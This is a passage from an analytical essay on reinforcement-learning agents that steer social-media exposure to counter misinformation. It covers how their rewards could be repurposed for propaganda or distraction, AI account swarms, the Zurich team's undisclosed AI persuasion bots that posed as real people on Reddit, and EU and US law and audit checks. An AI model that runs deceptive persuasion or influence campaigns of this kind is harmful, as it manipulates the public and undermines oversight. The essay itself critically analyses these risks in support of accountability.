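The two rewards that Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2017 keep the same value when exposures to false and corrective posts are swapped. If the three users in the earlier example had seen reports about the minister instead of false posts, and the agent were distributing denials instead of corrections, both rewards would rank its options the same way.

In the live Twitter test, every account posted about machine learning, so the choice of which accounts to label false was arbitrary. If the researchers had labeled the agent's three accounts as the false ones, the agent would have posted at the same rates.

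One denial per report doesn't drown out criticism, but a small change to the difference reward would do so:

R = −(1/n) Σ (Mᵢ − kFᵢ)²

Here Mᵢ is user i's exposure to the ministry's posts, Fᵢ is the user's exposure to critical ones, and k is the number of ministry posts the operator wants the user to see for each critical one. With k = 1, this is the 2017 formula. With k = 10, the operator wants a user who has seen four critical posts to see 40 from the ministry. The same mathematics still works, because multiplying a count by 10 multiplies its average by 10 and its average square by 100. But the agent would need a larger budget and enough accounts to publish the extra posts.

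In the 2017 model, the ministry couldn't make critical reports rarer, because the streams don't affect each other. But Qu and colleagues illustrate their method with one action that inhibits false news and another that excites true news. If true and false news inhibit each other, false posts can also suppress accurate ones. An operator could set a low target for criticism and let the agent learn which posts reduce it.

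Pagan and colleagues' recommender can choose posts without labels, but an operator could still misuse it by making ρ, the strength of the penalty on emotional posts, negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus. With an average mood of 0.78 and a ρ of −0.2, the recommender favors posts with an intensity of 0.78/0.8, or about 0.98. Since false statements tend to be more emotional, it would probably recommend more of them.

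A government might also find the penalty useful without changing it. A video of police beating a protester would score high for fear, disgust and shock, so the recommender would hold it back. Pagan and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the penalty automatically when misinformation surges during elections or crises. Measuring the share of false posts would require labels. An operator could label criticism as false and so make the whole feed calmer when people had reason to be angry.

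Researchers have long known that these methods don't depend on the message. *Optimal control of information epidemics modeled as Maki Thompson rumors* (2014) calculates when a campaigner should spend money to turn people into spreaders, and notes that such models cover "both useful and malicious information". Several of the methods behind corrective campaigns, including those of Zarezade and colleagues, began as ways to sell things or raise engagement.

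Real people respond differently to true and false posts, which may help propagandists. Pagan and colleagues cite research showing that misinformation spreads faster than the truth. If each accurate post directly triggered an average of 0.5 others and each false one 0.6, a paid accurate post would lead to 2 posts in total, including itself, and a paid false one to 2.5. A false campaign would get 25% more posts for the same money.

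Some designs are harder to use for propaganda. A model that writes Community Notes and learns from raters with opposing politics gains little by favouring one party, provided the operator doesn't choose the raters. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) proposes a change to X's ranking that moves exposure towards posts likely to draw more engagement. In simulations, this reduced exposure to low-credibility posts without judging what is true. A platform can add a classifier's judgement with a small weight, which limits the effect of wrong labels, but it could also raise that weight to favour one side.

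### Distraction as a strategy

The 2017 rewards count corrective posts regardless of topic, so an agent can reach its target with posts that change the subject. The Chinese government has used people to do this, according to *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017), which estimates that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year that pass for the opinions of ordinary people.

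King and colleagues' main evidence is an archive of leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district with fewer than half a million people. The archive contained 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014, and more than 200 government agencies wrote almost all of them. Staff might have reported only some kinds of post to their superiors, so the researchers then looked at everything published by the Weibo accounts named in the emails. They also examined posts by people other users had accused of working for the government.

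| Type of post | By people accused of working for the government | Reported in the leaked emails | All posts by the leaked Weibo accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | almost none | almost none |
| Arguing for the government or against its critics | 36% | almost none | 6% |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 23% |
| Factual reports | 8% | very few | 20% |
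| Cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans | 5% | 80% | 51% |

The posts mostly avoided controversy, although the public, journalists and most scholars had expected them to argue. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to draw attention away from events that might lead to protests. The timing of posts after riots in Shanshan in 2013 supports this. At 5:30 p.m. the district office sent round three popular posts about the unrest, and by 8:00 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. The people posting reacted in two and a half hours, while the agent in the live Twitter test could change its posting rates only every 12 hours.

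The office also acted before anything had happened. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts about veterans and martyrs, came around a festival for honouring the dead that has often drawn protests. The 2017 agent couldn't have planned this because its model uses fixed base rates and doesn't account for holidays, though adding a calendar would be easy.

The emails show what the government published, but not whether the posts distracted anyone. King and colleagues infer the purpose from the timing, the content and instructions such as "promote unity and stability through positive publicity". Many of the posts may have had few readers, since more than half of those with a known location were comments on government websites. The national total is an extrapolation, though the researchers found a similar pattern when they extended the analysis beyond Zhanggong.

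A government that regulates platforms can also change the feed. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation services to spread "positive energy" and to show content that fits mainstream values in prominent places, such as front pages and lists of trending searches. A platform could carry out such an order by setting an exposure target for approved posts.

Researchers have proposed a related technique for countering harmful content. Hirakura (2025), in *Method for Mitigating Attention to Inappropriate Content Based on Attention Dynamics Model*, suggests having one account imitate another so that they compete for the same audience. In the simplified model, attention settles at

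A = Kζ/(1 + ζμλ)

where A is a weighted average of the attention each account gets, K is the most attention an account can get, ζ is how fast boredom fades, and λ rises with the strength of competition. The remaining number, μ, depends on the structure of the network. If K is 100 and both ζ and μ are 1, raising λ from 1 to 3 reduces average attention from 50 to 25.

Imitation works best when the target is central to the competition and the imitator is marginal. Hirakura prefers this approach to removing posts, which can suppress opinions unfairly. But the formula doesn't require the target's posts to be inappropriate, so a government could use it against an investigative journalist. The method also lowers the average for all competing accounts, so it could hurt others who report on the same subject. Because no posts are deleted, the journalist would have little basis for a complaint.

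### Automated campaigns

A large campaign doesn't necessarily reach many people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) discusses the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This doesn't prove that the campaign failed, because the agency may also have wanted to spread general distrust. But the agency relied on human staff, which limited how many messages it could produce and test.

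Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove this limit. They describe swarms of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. Such accounts could make an opinion look more popular than it is, or harass journalists until they withdraw from public life. Reinforcement learning agents could run thousands of experiments an hour to find out which messages work.

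Most of this is a forecast. The documented cases cited are simpler, such as deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Those articles seem to reach mainly the programs that collect text for training language models. A campaign like this could change what chatbots tell people without any of its posts appearing in a feed, so counting exposures would miss it.

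A swarm could also run many experiments and still learn little. The Kenyan and Nigerian study needed about 13,000 people to rule out that sending no message was the best policy. Most political messages probably have small effects too, so a swarm would need a great many people to measure them, however fast it could write. Likes and replies are much easier to measure, so a swarm would probably learn to attract attention long before it learned to persuade.

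A matching swarm of honest accounts may not restore the balance. Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms often reward outrage and fear, and that people with good intentions can't ethically use deception or impersonation. In practice, well-intentioned efforts can also involve deception. A 2021 test of public corrections on Twitter used bots that looked like real people, and a campaign that secretly pays debunkers presents paid speech as spontaneous.

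Schroeder and colleagues consider openly labelled counter-messages from defensive AI agents, but call them "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They would allow them only under independent oversight and where someone has verified that manipulation is taking place. They also warn that too many defensive posts could crowd out human voices. Both 2017 rewards can encourage this, because countering a larger false campaign takes more corrective posts.

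### What an attacker gains from knowing the network

Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017), in *Fake News in Social Networks*, used reinforcement learning to simulate the users themselves. Ten users judge whether a claim is true. Each receives a private hint, a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false. Over 20 rounds, they see whether the users they are connected to endorse or oppose the claim, and they earn a reward for each round in which they judge it correctly.

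A user who relied only on their own hint would be right 69% of the time. Averaging all ten users' hints would raise this to 94%, and the trained users came close to that. The attacker then shifts one user's hint by 3 in the wrong direction, as a targeted advertisement might. This moves the average by 0.3, so simple averaging would be right only 74% of the time. In one simulated run, seven of the ten users started with the correct judgement, but all ten ended with the wrong one.

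The damage depended on whom the attacker chose. In a network with a few well-connected users, average accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points. In a star-shaped network, where everyone is connected only to one central user, it fell by 10 to 40 points, and attacking the central user did the most harm. Targeting users with weak hints did roughly twice as much damage as choosing targets at random. But when the users had trained with an attacker present, they relied less on their neighbours, and accuracy fell by 0 to 12 points.

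Ten simulated users who want to be right are a poor stand-in for a real public, since many people share claims because they like them. However, Aymanns, Foerster and colleagues (2022) tested some of the predictions on human participants in a later version, *Fake News in Social Networks*, and the results agreed with the model. They also found that spreading an attack over several users works better than concentrating it on a few, which favours attackers with many accounts.

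Other researchers use language models to simulate such contests. In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (2025), one agent spreads misinformation, another debunks it, and a third rates how potent their messages are. The simulated population rejects misinformation that is too strong, so the attacker can't simply exaggerate. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) warns that a message written by a language model may not express the position the campaign intended, which makes the campaign's success harder to measure.

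### Should researchers publish these methods?

The need for data is a weaker barrier to misuse than it seems, which undercuts one argument for publishing the methods: that outsiders lack the data, feedback and reach to misuse them. A university team collected the follower links and two months of activity that the 2017 agent needed. Once trained, the later agent by Xu and colleagues needs less information. The posting algorithms by Zarezade and colleagues take only a few lines of code, and RedQueen needs hardly any data.

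Outsiders can also get some feedback. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an auditing tool that uses reinforcement learning to learn which likes and views make TikTok show an account videos with a chosen topic and mood. The tool worked without access to TikTok's internal data, but it steered only what the auditors' own accounts received, which is much easier than steering what other people see.

The strongest barrier to spreading propaganda this way is reach, as the Russian campaign of 2016 suggests. An outsider has to win followers or pay people who have them, whereas a platform controls the feed and a government can order hundreds of agencies to post. The need for reach may therefore limit small groups, but it doesn't limit platforms and governments, which could do the most harm.

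A second argument is that propagandists can already do this without academic research. The staff in Zhanggong timed their posts by hand, and Schroeder and colleagues report that private companies sell coordinated influence campaigns at very low prices. The published algorithms may add little. The correlation reward is proportional to the number of corrective exposures, so a random policy could have closed the 2017 agent's lead of roughly 20% by giving everyone 20% more exposures. Extra posts cost little for a propagandist who generates them with a language model. But the agent's lead grew with the size of the network, so it might be larger on a real platform.

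Publication can also help defenders. The simulated users who had trained with an attacker lost less accuracy, and Schroeder and colleagues want researchers to test detection systems against simulated swarms. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists adversarial training, in which a detector is trained on simulated attacks, among the main defences under study. All of this requires somebody to build realistic attackers, and a simulator that contains both sides can help improve either. Defenders benefit most clearly from knowing that attacks exist and what they look like, which researchers can share without publishing a ready-to-use agent.

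Open publication also lets outsiders find faults in methods that platforms might adopt. The correlation reward rises with the number of false posts, and outsiders could discover this only because the formula was public. If a platform used the same formula in secret, its users could not find the fault.

The general algorithms seem safe enough to publish, since they give attackers little they don't already have. Estimates of how strongly particular people influence one another, or of who is easiest to mislead, are more dangerous. Aymanns and colleagues recommend that regulators and platforms restrict access to information about users' beliefs and connections. But independent auditors would need much of the same information to check whether a platform's corrective campaign was actually countering misinformation.

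## Who should decide, and how could they be checked?

The published algorithms leave four decisions to whoever operates a corrective agent: which posts count as false, what the target level is, which users the agent steers, and when it stops. So far, researchers have made all four. On a real network, different people could make them, because they call for different kinds of judgement. Whether a post is false is mostly a matter of evidence, but how many corrections people should see is a question of values that fact-checking can't settle.

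### Which posts count as false

Platform staff can label a post within minutes and see everything on the platform. But their employer has commercial and political interests, and a new owner or policy can suddenly change the labels. Independent fact-checkers publish their reasons, so others can dispute them, but they are slow and often depend on the platform for funding. A crowd whose members disagree about politics is harder to accuse of bias, but it rarely reaches a verdict on the claims that divide it most.

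Users could also choose whose labels to apply. This respects their judgement, but people who believe a hoax will probably trust the sources that spread it. Voters can remove a government, and governments know some facts better than anyone else, such as when polling stations close. However, the disputed claims are often about the government itself, like the claim about the corrupt minister in the earlier example.

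Meta announced its move from fact-checkers to Community Notes in January 2025, and later that year it stopped showing new fact-check labels in the United States, according to a statement quoted in Social Media Today. Meta still decides the most serious cases itself. According to its *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, it continues to remove misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

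Outside the United States, Meta has renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 but reduced their funding, according to media reports cited in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published this opinion in March 2026 after Meta asked which countries should not get notes. The Board neither endorses nor opposes the expansion. It recommends that Meta leave out countries with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks until it can show that its safeguards work, and not introduce notes at all during crises and long conflicts.

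The Board also worries about how note-selection algorithms measure disagreement between raters, because X's algorithm assumes that a single scale can describe it. Suppose 90 of 100 raters belong to an ethnic majority, and both the majority and the minority are split evenly between two parties. If all 90 approve a misleading note about the minority, the note has 90% support in each party. An algorithm that measures only party differences would treat this as broad agreement.

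The Board asked Meta to explain every six months how it chooses countries. Meta says it is implementing this in part. It intends to keep the Board informed, but they have not yet agreed on what the reports will contain.

In June 2026, a single AI writer produced 52% of the Community Notes that X showed widely (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The writer belongs to SpaceXAI, whose staff also run Community Notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed in 2025, and they don't approve everything. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test of another AI writer, in which 13% of the AI's notes got enough support to appear, compared with 18% of human ones.

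But raters can only choose among notes that somebody has written. On 42% of the posts with a published note in June, no human had written a note. SpaceXAI's writer also predicts which posts are likely to get a published note and works on those first, so it probably gives lower priority to claims that divide the raters. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors had written half of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and warned that power was passing to a few hobbyists and researchers. The June figures suggest that the company itself holds much of that power.

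A corrective agent would need labels for many posts, but crowds supply few. Even on X, notes appeared on only 20.5% of the posts that a news agency's fact-checkers had debunked, by Mantzarlis's count. An agent that took its labels only from notes would have no labels for the other four fifths. In *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*, Full Fact welcomes the Board's doubts about relying on notes alone. As a fact-checking organisation, Full Fact has an interest in the outcome, but the coverage figures support its view.

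A network of European fact-checkers suggested to the Board that certified fact-checkers' notes could appear automatically, or that their votes could count for more. A similar arrangement would suit a corrective agent, with fact-checkers supplying labels quickly and a politically mixed crowd able to overturn them.

### How much correction is enough

Fact-checkers can establish that a cancer cure is fake, but not how many corrections the people who saw it should get. They know which falsehoods are dangerous, but if the campaign pays them for each correction, they earn more from a higher target. Platform staff can tell from their data which targets the agent can reach. But if false posts keep people on the platform, the company has a reason to set a low target.

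Crowds haven't made this decision yet. Contributors to Community Notes rate individual notes, but nobody votes on how many notes there should be. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could hear evidence and recommend a target. It would have no stake in the result, but people who disliked the target couldn't vote the panel out.

Each user could set their own target, since Farajtabar and colleagues' 2016 method accepts a different one for each user. In an earlier example, five users each saw 20 false posts. If two of them set their target to zero, the campaign could match at most 60 of the 100 false exposures, and those two might keep sharing hoaxes with everyone else. This is a drawback, but the alternative is to correct people against their will.

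A government that sets exposure targets before an election is deciding how often voters hear its side. One argument for letting it do so is that governments already limit pollution, and a false claim about drinking water is a similar threat to public health. It would be safer for the law to make operators publish and justify their own targets, and to cap the number of corrective posts a person can get. With a cap of five a day, the ministry in the earlier example couldn't answer four critical posts with 40 of its own, whoever supplied the labels.

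### Whom to steer and when to stop

The same five groups could also choose the audience or stop the agent.

| Who decides | Choosing which users to steer | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | They have the best records of who saw a false post, but these records also reveal people's politics | They can act at once, but might give in to an advertiser or a politician |
| Fact-checkers | They know whom a false claim endangers, but not who has seen it | They can withdraw a wrong label, but may not notice other harm to users |
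| Crowds | A note goes to everyone who sees the post, so nobody has to pick individuals, but people who saw the post earlier may miss it | They can vote down a bad correction, but organised groups can vote too |
| Users | They can agree to take part, but volunteers may need corrections least | They can leave, but this doesn't protect anyone else |
| Governments | They can warn everyone in a flooded town, but could also single out undecided voters | A court can order a stop and give reasons, but a minister could stop corrections of their own false claims |

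The safest rule for choosing who sees a correction is to send it only to people who saw the original claim. The operator needs a record of what people saw, but doesn't have to guess their politics or how easily they can be persuaded. An outsider can also check whether the operator followed the rule.

Stopping an agent can also be an abuse of power, for instance if a platform ends a campaign against election hoaxes a week before the vote. One solution would be to let any of several people pause the agent for a day but require an independent body to approve a longer pause.

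Stopping the agent also doesn't undo the effects of what it has already done. When the moderator in the earlier example pushed for an hour, two fifths of the extra posts came after the push ended. If a correction turns out to be wrong, someone has to send a retraction to the people who received it, and that requires the operator to have kept a record of who they are.

### What European law requires

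The main EU law on platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA). The text that the Council of the European Union published in 2022 places the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to elections, public health and freedom of expression, among other things, and take steps to reduce them. They must do this every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. False posts may be one such risk, and the law lists changing the recommender as one possible remedy. But a corrective agent could itself threaten free expression, so the platform would have to assess that risk too.

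All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. If the agent worked through the feed, a target level for corrective posts would probably count as such a criterion, but the law would require the platform only to explain it in plain language, without giving a formula. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, which could still contain corrective posts if the platform didn't use profiles to select them. In May 2026 Ireland's media regulator opened formal investigations of Facebook, partly to find out whether users can choose their preferred recommender system.

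The DSA protects people better against removal than against correction. A platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must tell the author why. The author then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. If still unhappy, the author can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding.

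These rights apply only when a platform restricts something. If an agent leaves a post up and shows its readers a rebuttal, neither the author nor the readers have a right to an explanation or an appeal under these rules. A rebuttal is milder than a restriction, but a mistaken one can still damage the author's reputation.

In a crisis, which the DSA defines as a serious threat to public security or public health, the European Commission can order the largest platforms to act if the board of national regulators recommends it. The Commission must publish the order. It lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. Each platform chooses its own measures, so a platform could respond by switching on a corrective agent, but the Commission couldn't require it to.

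EDRi's *Public statement on new crisis response mechanism and other last minute additions* (2022), which other civil society groups signed, expressed serious concerns about this power while the EU was negotiating the law. *The DSA's Crisis Response Mechanism* defends it as necessary to protect people's right to reliable information. Leaving the choice of measures to platforms limits the danger of official censorship, but the Commission can make a platform review measures that the Commission considers ineffective. The Commission is now preparing a protocol for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

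The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million, partly for not giving researchers access to public data (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). It accepted X's plan to fix this more than seven months later (Chapman, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, 2026). It has also extended an investigation of X to cover how the platform manages the risks of its recommender systems (data.europa.eu, *The Digital Services Act in action*).

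The case closest to a corrective agent concerns TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 2026) objects to "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing people similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. The finding isn't final, but the Commission treats repeated exposure as a possible harm. An agent that showed anxious people one correction after another about a disease could face the same objection.

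The regulator itself is hard to check. The European Commission didn't publish its decision against X, and outsiders could read it only because a US House of Representatives committee released it, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

The EU's AI Act adds a ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

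Accurate corrections from a clearly labelled source would almost certainly be legal under this article. An agent that used fake human accounts to talk people out of getting vaccinated might break the law. If the same accounts spread accurate corrections, they would still be deceptive, but significant harm would be hard to show.

### What US law allows

US law gives platforms wide freedom to decide what they show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of the laws' effects. But the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform that compiles a feed according to its own standards, and that a state can't interfere merely to get a balance of views it prefers.

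The majority left open whether this protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that chose to show one correction for every false post would be applying a standard of its own, so its agent would probably have stronger protection than one that only maximizes clicks. A law that required or banned corrective agents on platforms would be hard to defend in court.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several individuals accused federal agencies of pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to get an injunction because they hadn't adequately shown that the government caused their harm. It therefore didn't decide whether the agencies had broken the law.

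The parties agreed to settle the case in March 2026, and a judge signed the settlement, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden consent decree*. For ten years, the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, a federal public health agency and a federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish platforms unless they remove or reduce protected posts, "including through altering their algorithms". Officials can still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong.

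The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuits* (2026) presents the settlement as a defence of Americans' right to speak online, but the ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms. Only the parties can enforce it, and the court can only order officials to withdraw a statement and declare it void.

The decree also mentions removing posts and making them less visible, but not adding them. An agency that threatened a platform to make it promote official rebuttals could argue that the decree didn't apply, although promoting some posts makes others less visible. The First Amendment would apply either way. Neither the two rulings nor the settlement gives users a right to know that a platform is steering what they see.

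### Consent and disclosure

Xu and colleagues ruled out spreading fake news among real users because they considered it immoral. They considered consent only for the debunkers, but a real campaign would also affect the people who read the corrections and those whose posts it corrects.

In 2025 it emerged that a University of Zurich team had experimented on Reddit users without asking them. The team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their own views. The accounts didn't disclose the use of AI, and some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). According to the team's draft, as reported in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment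 on Reddit users*, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the awards members give to comments that change their minds.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. Their critics replied that deceiving people without their consent was harmful in itself and that members might stop trusting one another. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its members.

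The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the results important. Its ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but its advice wasn't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

The Zurich team needed secrecy to measure how persuasive undisclosed AI can be. A corrective campaign can't use the same defence, because it can correct a false claim and say openly who is behind it. X, for example, tells raters when AI has written a note. Disclosure may make some corrections less persuasive, but without it people can't judge whether the source has an interest in the matter.

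Consent is harder to get in a controlled experiment because people may behave differently if they know which group they are in. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok's work, suggested asking people whether they accept a type of secret rather than the particular one. A platform could ask users whether they would join tests of corrective posts sometime in the next year, then divide the volunteers into groups at random without telling them when a test begins. But the results might not apply to people who refuse, who may see more false posts than the volunteers.

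### Checks on the agent

Parts of a system of oversight already exist, but they were built for other purposes.

| Check | What it would involve | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published reward and target | The formula, its weights, the target levels and any changes to them | X publishes the code of its notes algorithm, and SpaceXAI that of its AI writer. The DSA requires only a description of the main criteria |
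| Log of interventions | The time of each corrective post, the claim it answers, the source of the label and the number of people reached | X publishes data on notes and ratings. The DSA requires a public archive of advertisements but not of other promoted posts |
| Randomized holdout | A group that gets no corrective posts for several months | The DSA doesn't specifically require one |
| Outside audit | Independent experts with access to the labels, logs and code | The largest platforms in the EU need a yearly audit |
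| Appeal | A way to challenge a label or a correction | EU users can challenge removal or demotion, but these rules don't cover an added rebuttal |
| Opt-out | A setting that turns corrective posts off | The largest platforms in the EU must offer a feed without profiling, which isn't the same thing |
| Authorized stop | A named person outside the project who can halt the agent | The DSA requires independent compliance officers but doesn't explicitly let them halt a system |

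An outside campaign that buys advertisements is easier to check in the EU than a platform that changes its own feed. The advertisement archive required by the Digital Services Act (DSA) must show who paid, which groups the advertiser targeted and how many people the advertisement reached, and keep this information for a year after the advertisement last ran. The DSA also bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data such as political opinions. Neither rule covers corrective posts that aren't advertisements.

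Some checks need much smaller samples than others. An auditor would need to check just over 200 accurate posts from each side by hand to have an 80% chance of detecting the political bias of the classifier in the earlier example, which mislabelled 2% of accurate posts from one side and 8% from the other. Detecting a small drop in sharing with a holdout group takes hundreds of thousands of people, as calculated earlier, so it makes sense to audit the labels first. With a complete log and the published formula, the auditor could also recalculate past rewards to check whether the agent was really rewarded for meeting the announced target.

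The DSA's yearly audits are less specific. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row.

Researchers could look more closely at a single agent. If a national regulator approves their project, the largest platforms must give them data to study risks and the measures against those risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results for free. A platform has 15 days to object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. This would be a good way to examine estimates of who influences whom, which are too dangerous to publish.

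X already sets daily limits for AI note writers automatically, based on each writer's hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Human writers average only 1.4% (10.4% helpful minus 9.0% rejected), so an AI writer has to do much better than people to work on a large scale. An operator could set a corrective agent's budget in the same way, but, as with note-writing models trained on ratings, the agent might then correct only what nobody disputes.

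For this reason, a person also needs the power to stop the agent. The DSA requires each of the largest platforms to have a head of compliance who reports directly to its management body and can't be removed without that body's approval. This officer can warn management about risks, but the law doesn't mention a power to switch anything off.

Chapman argues that fines alone won't make platforms safer and that independent monitoring has to continue after a decision. The shopping platform AliExpress accepted a monitoring trustee in 2025 as part of its commitments to the Commission. A similar trustee could read a corrective agent's logs and pause the agent, and the operator would need the trustee's agreement to restart it.
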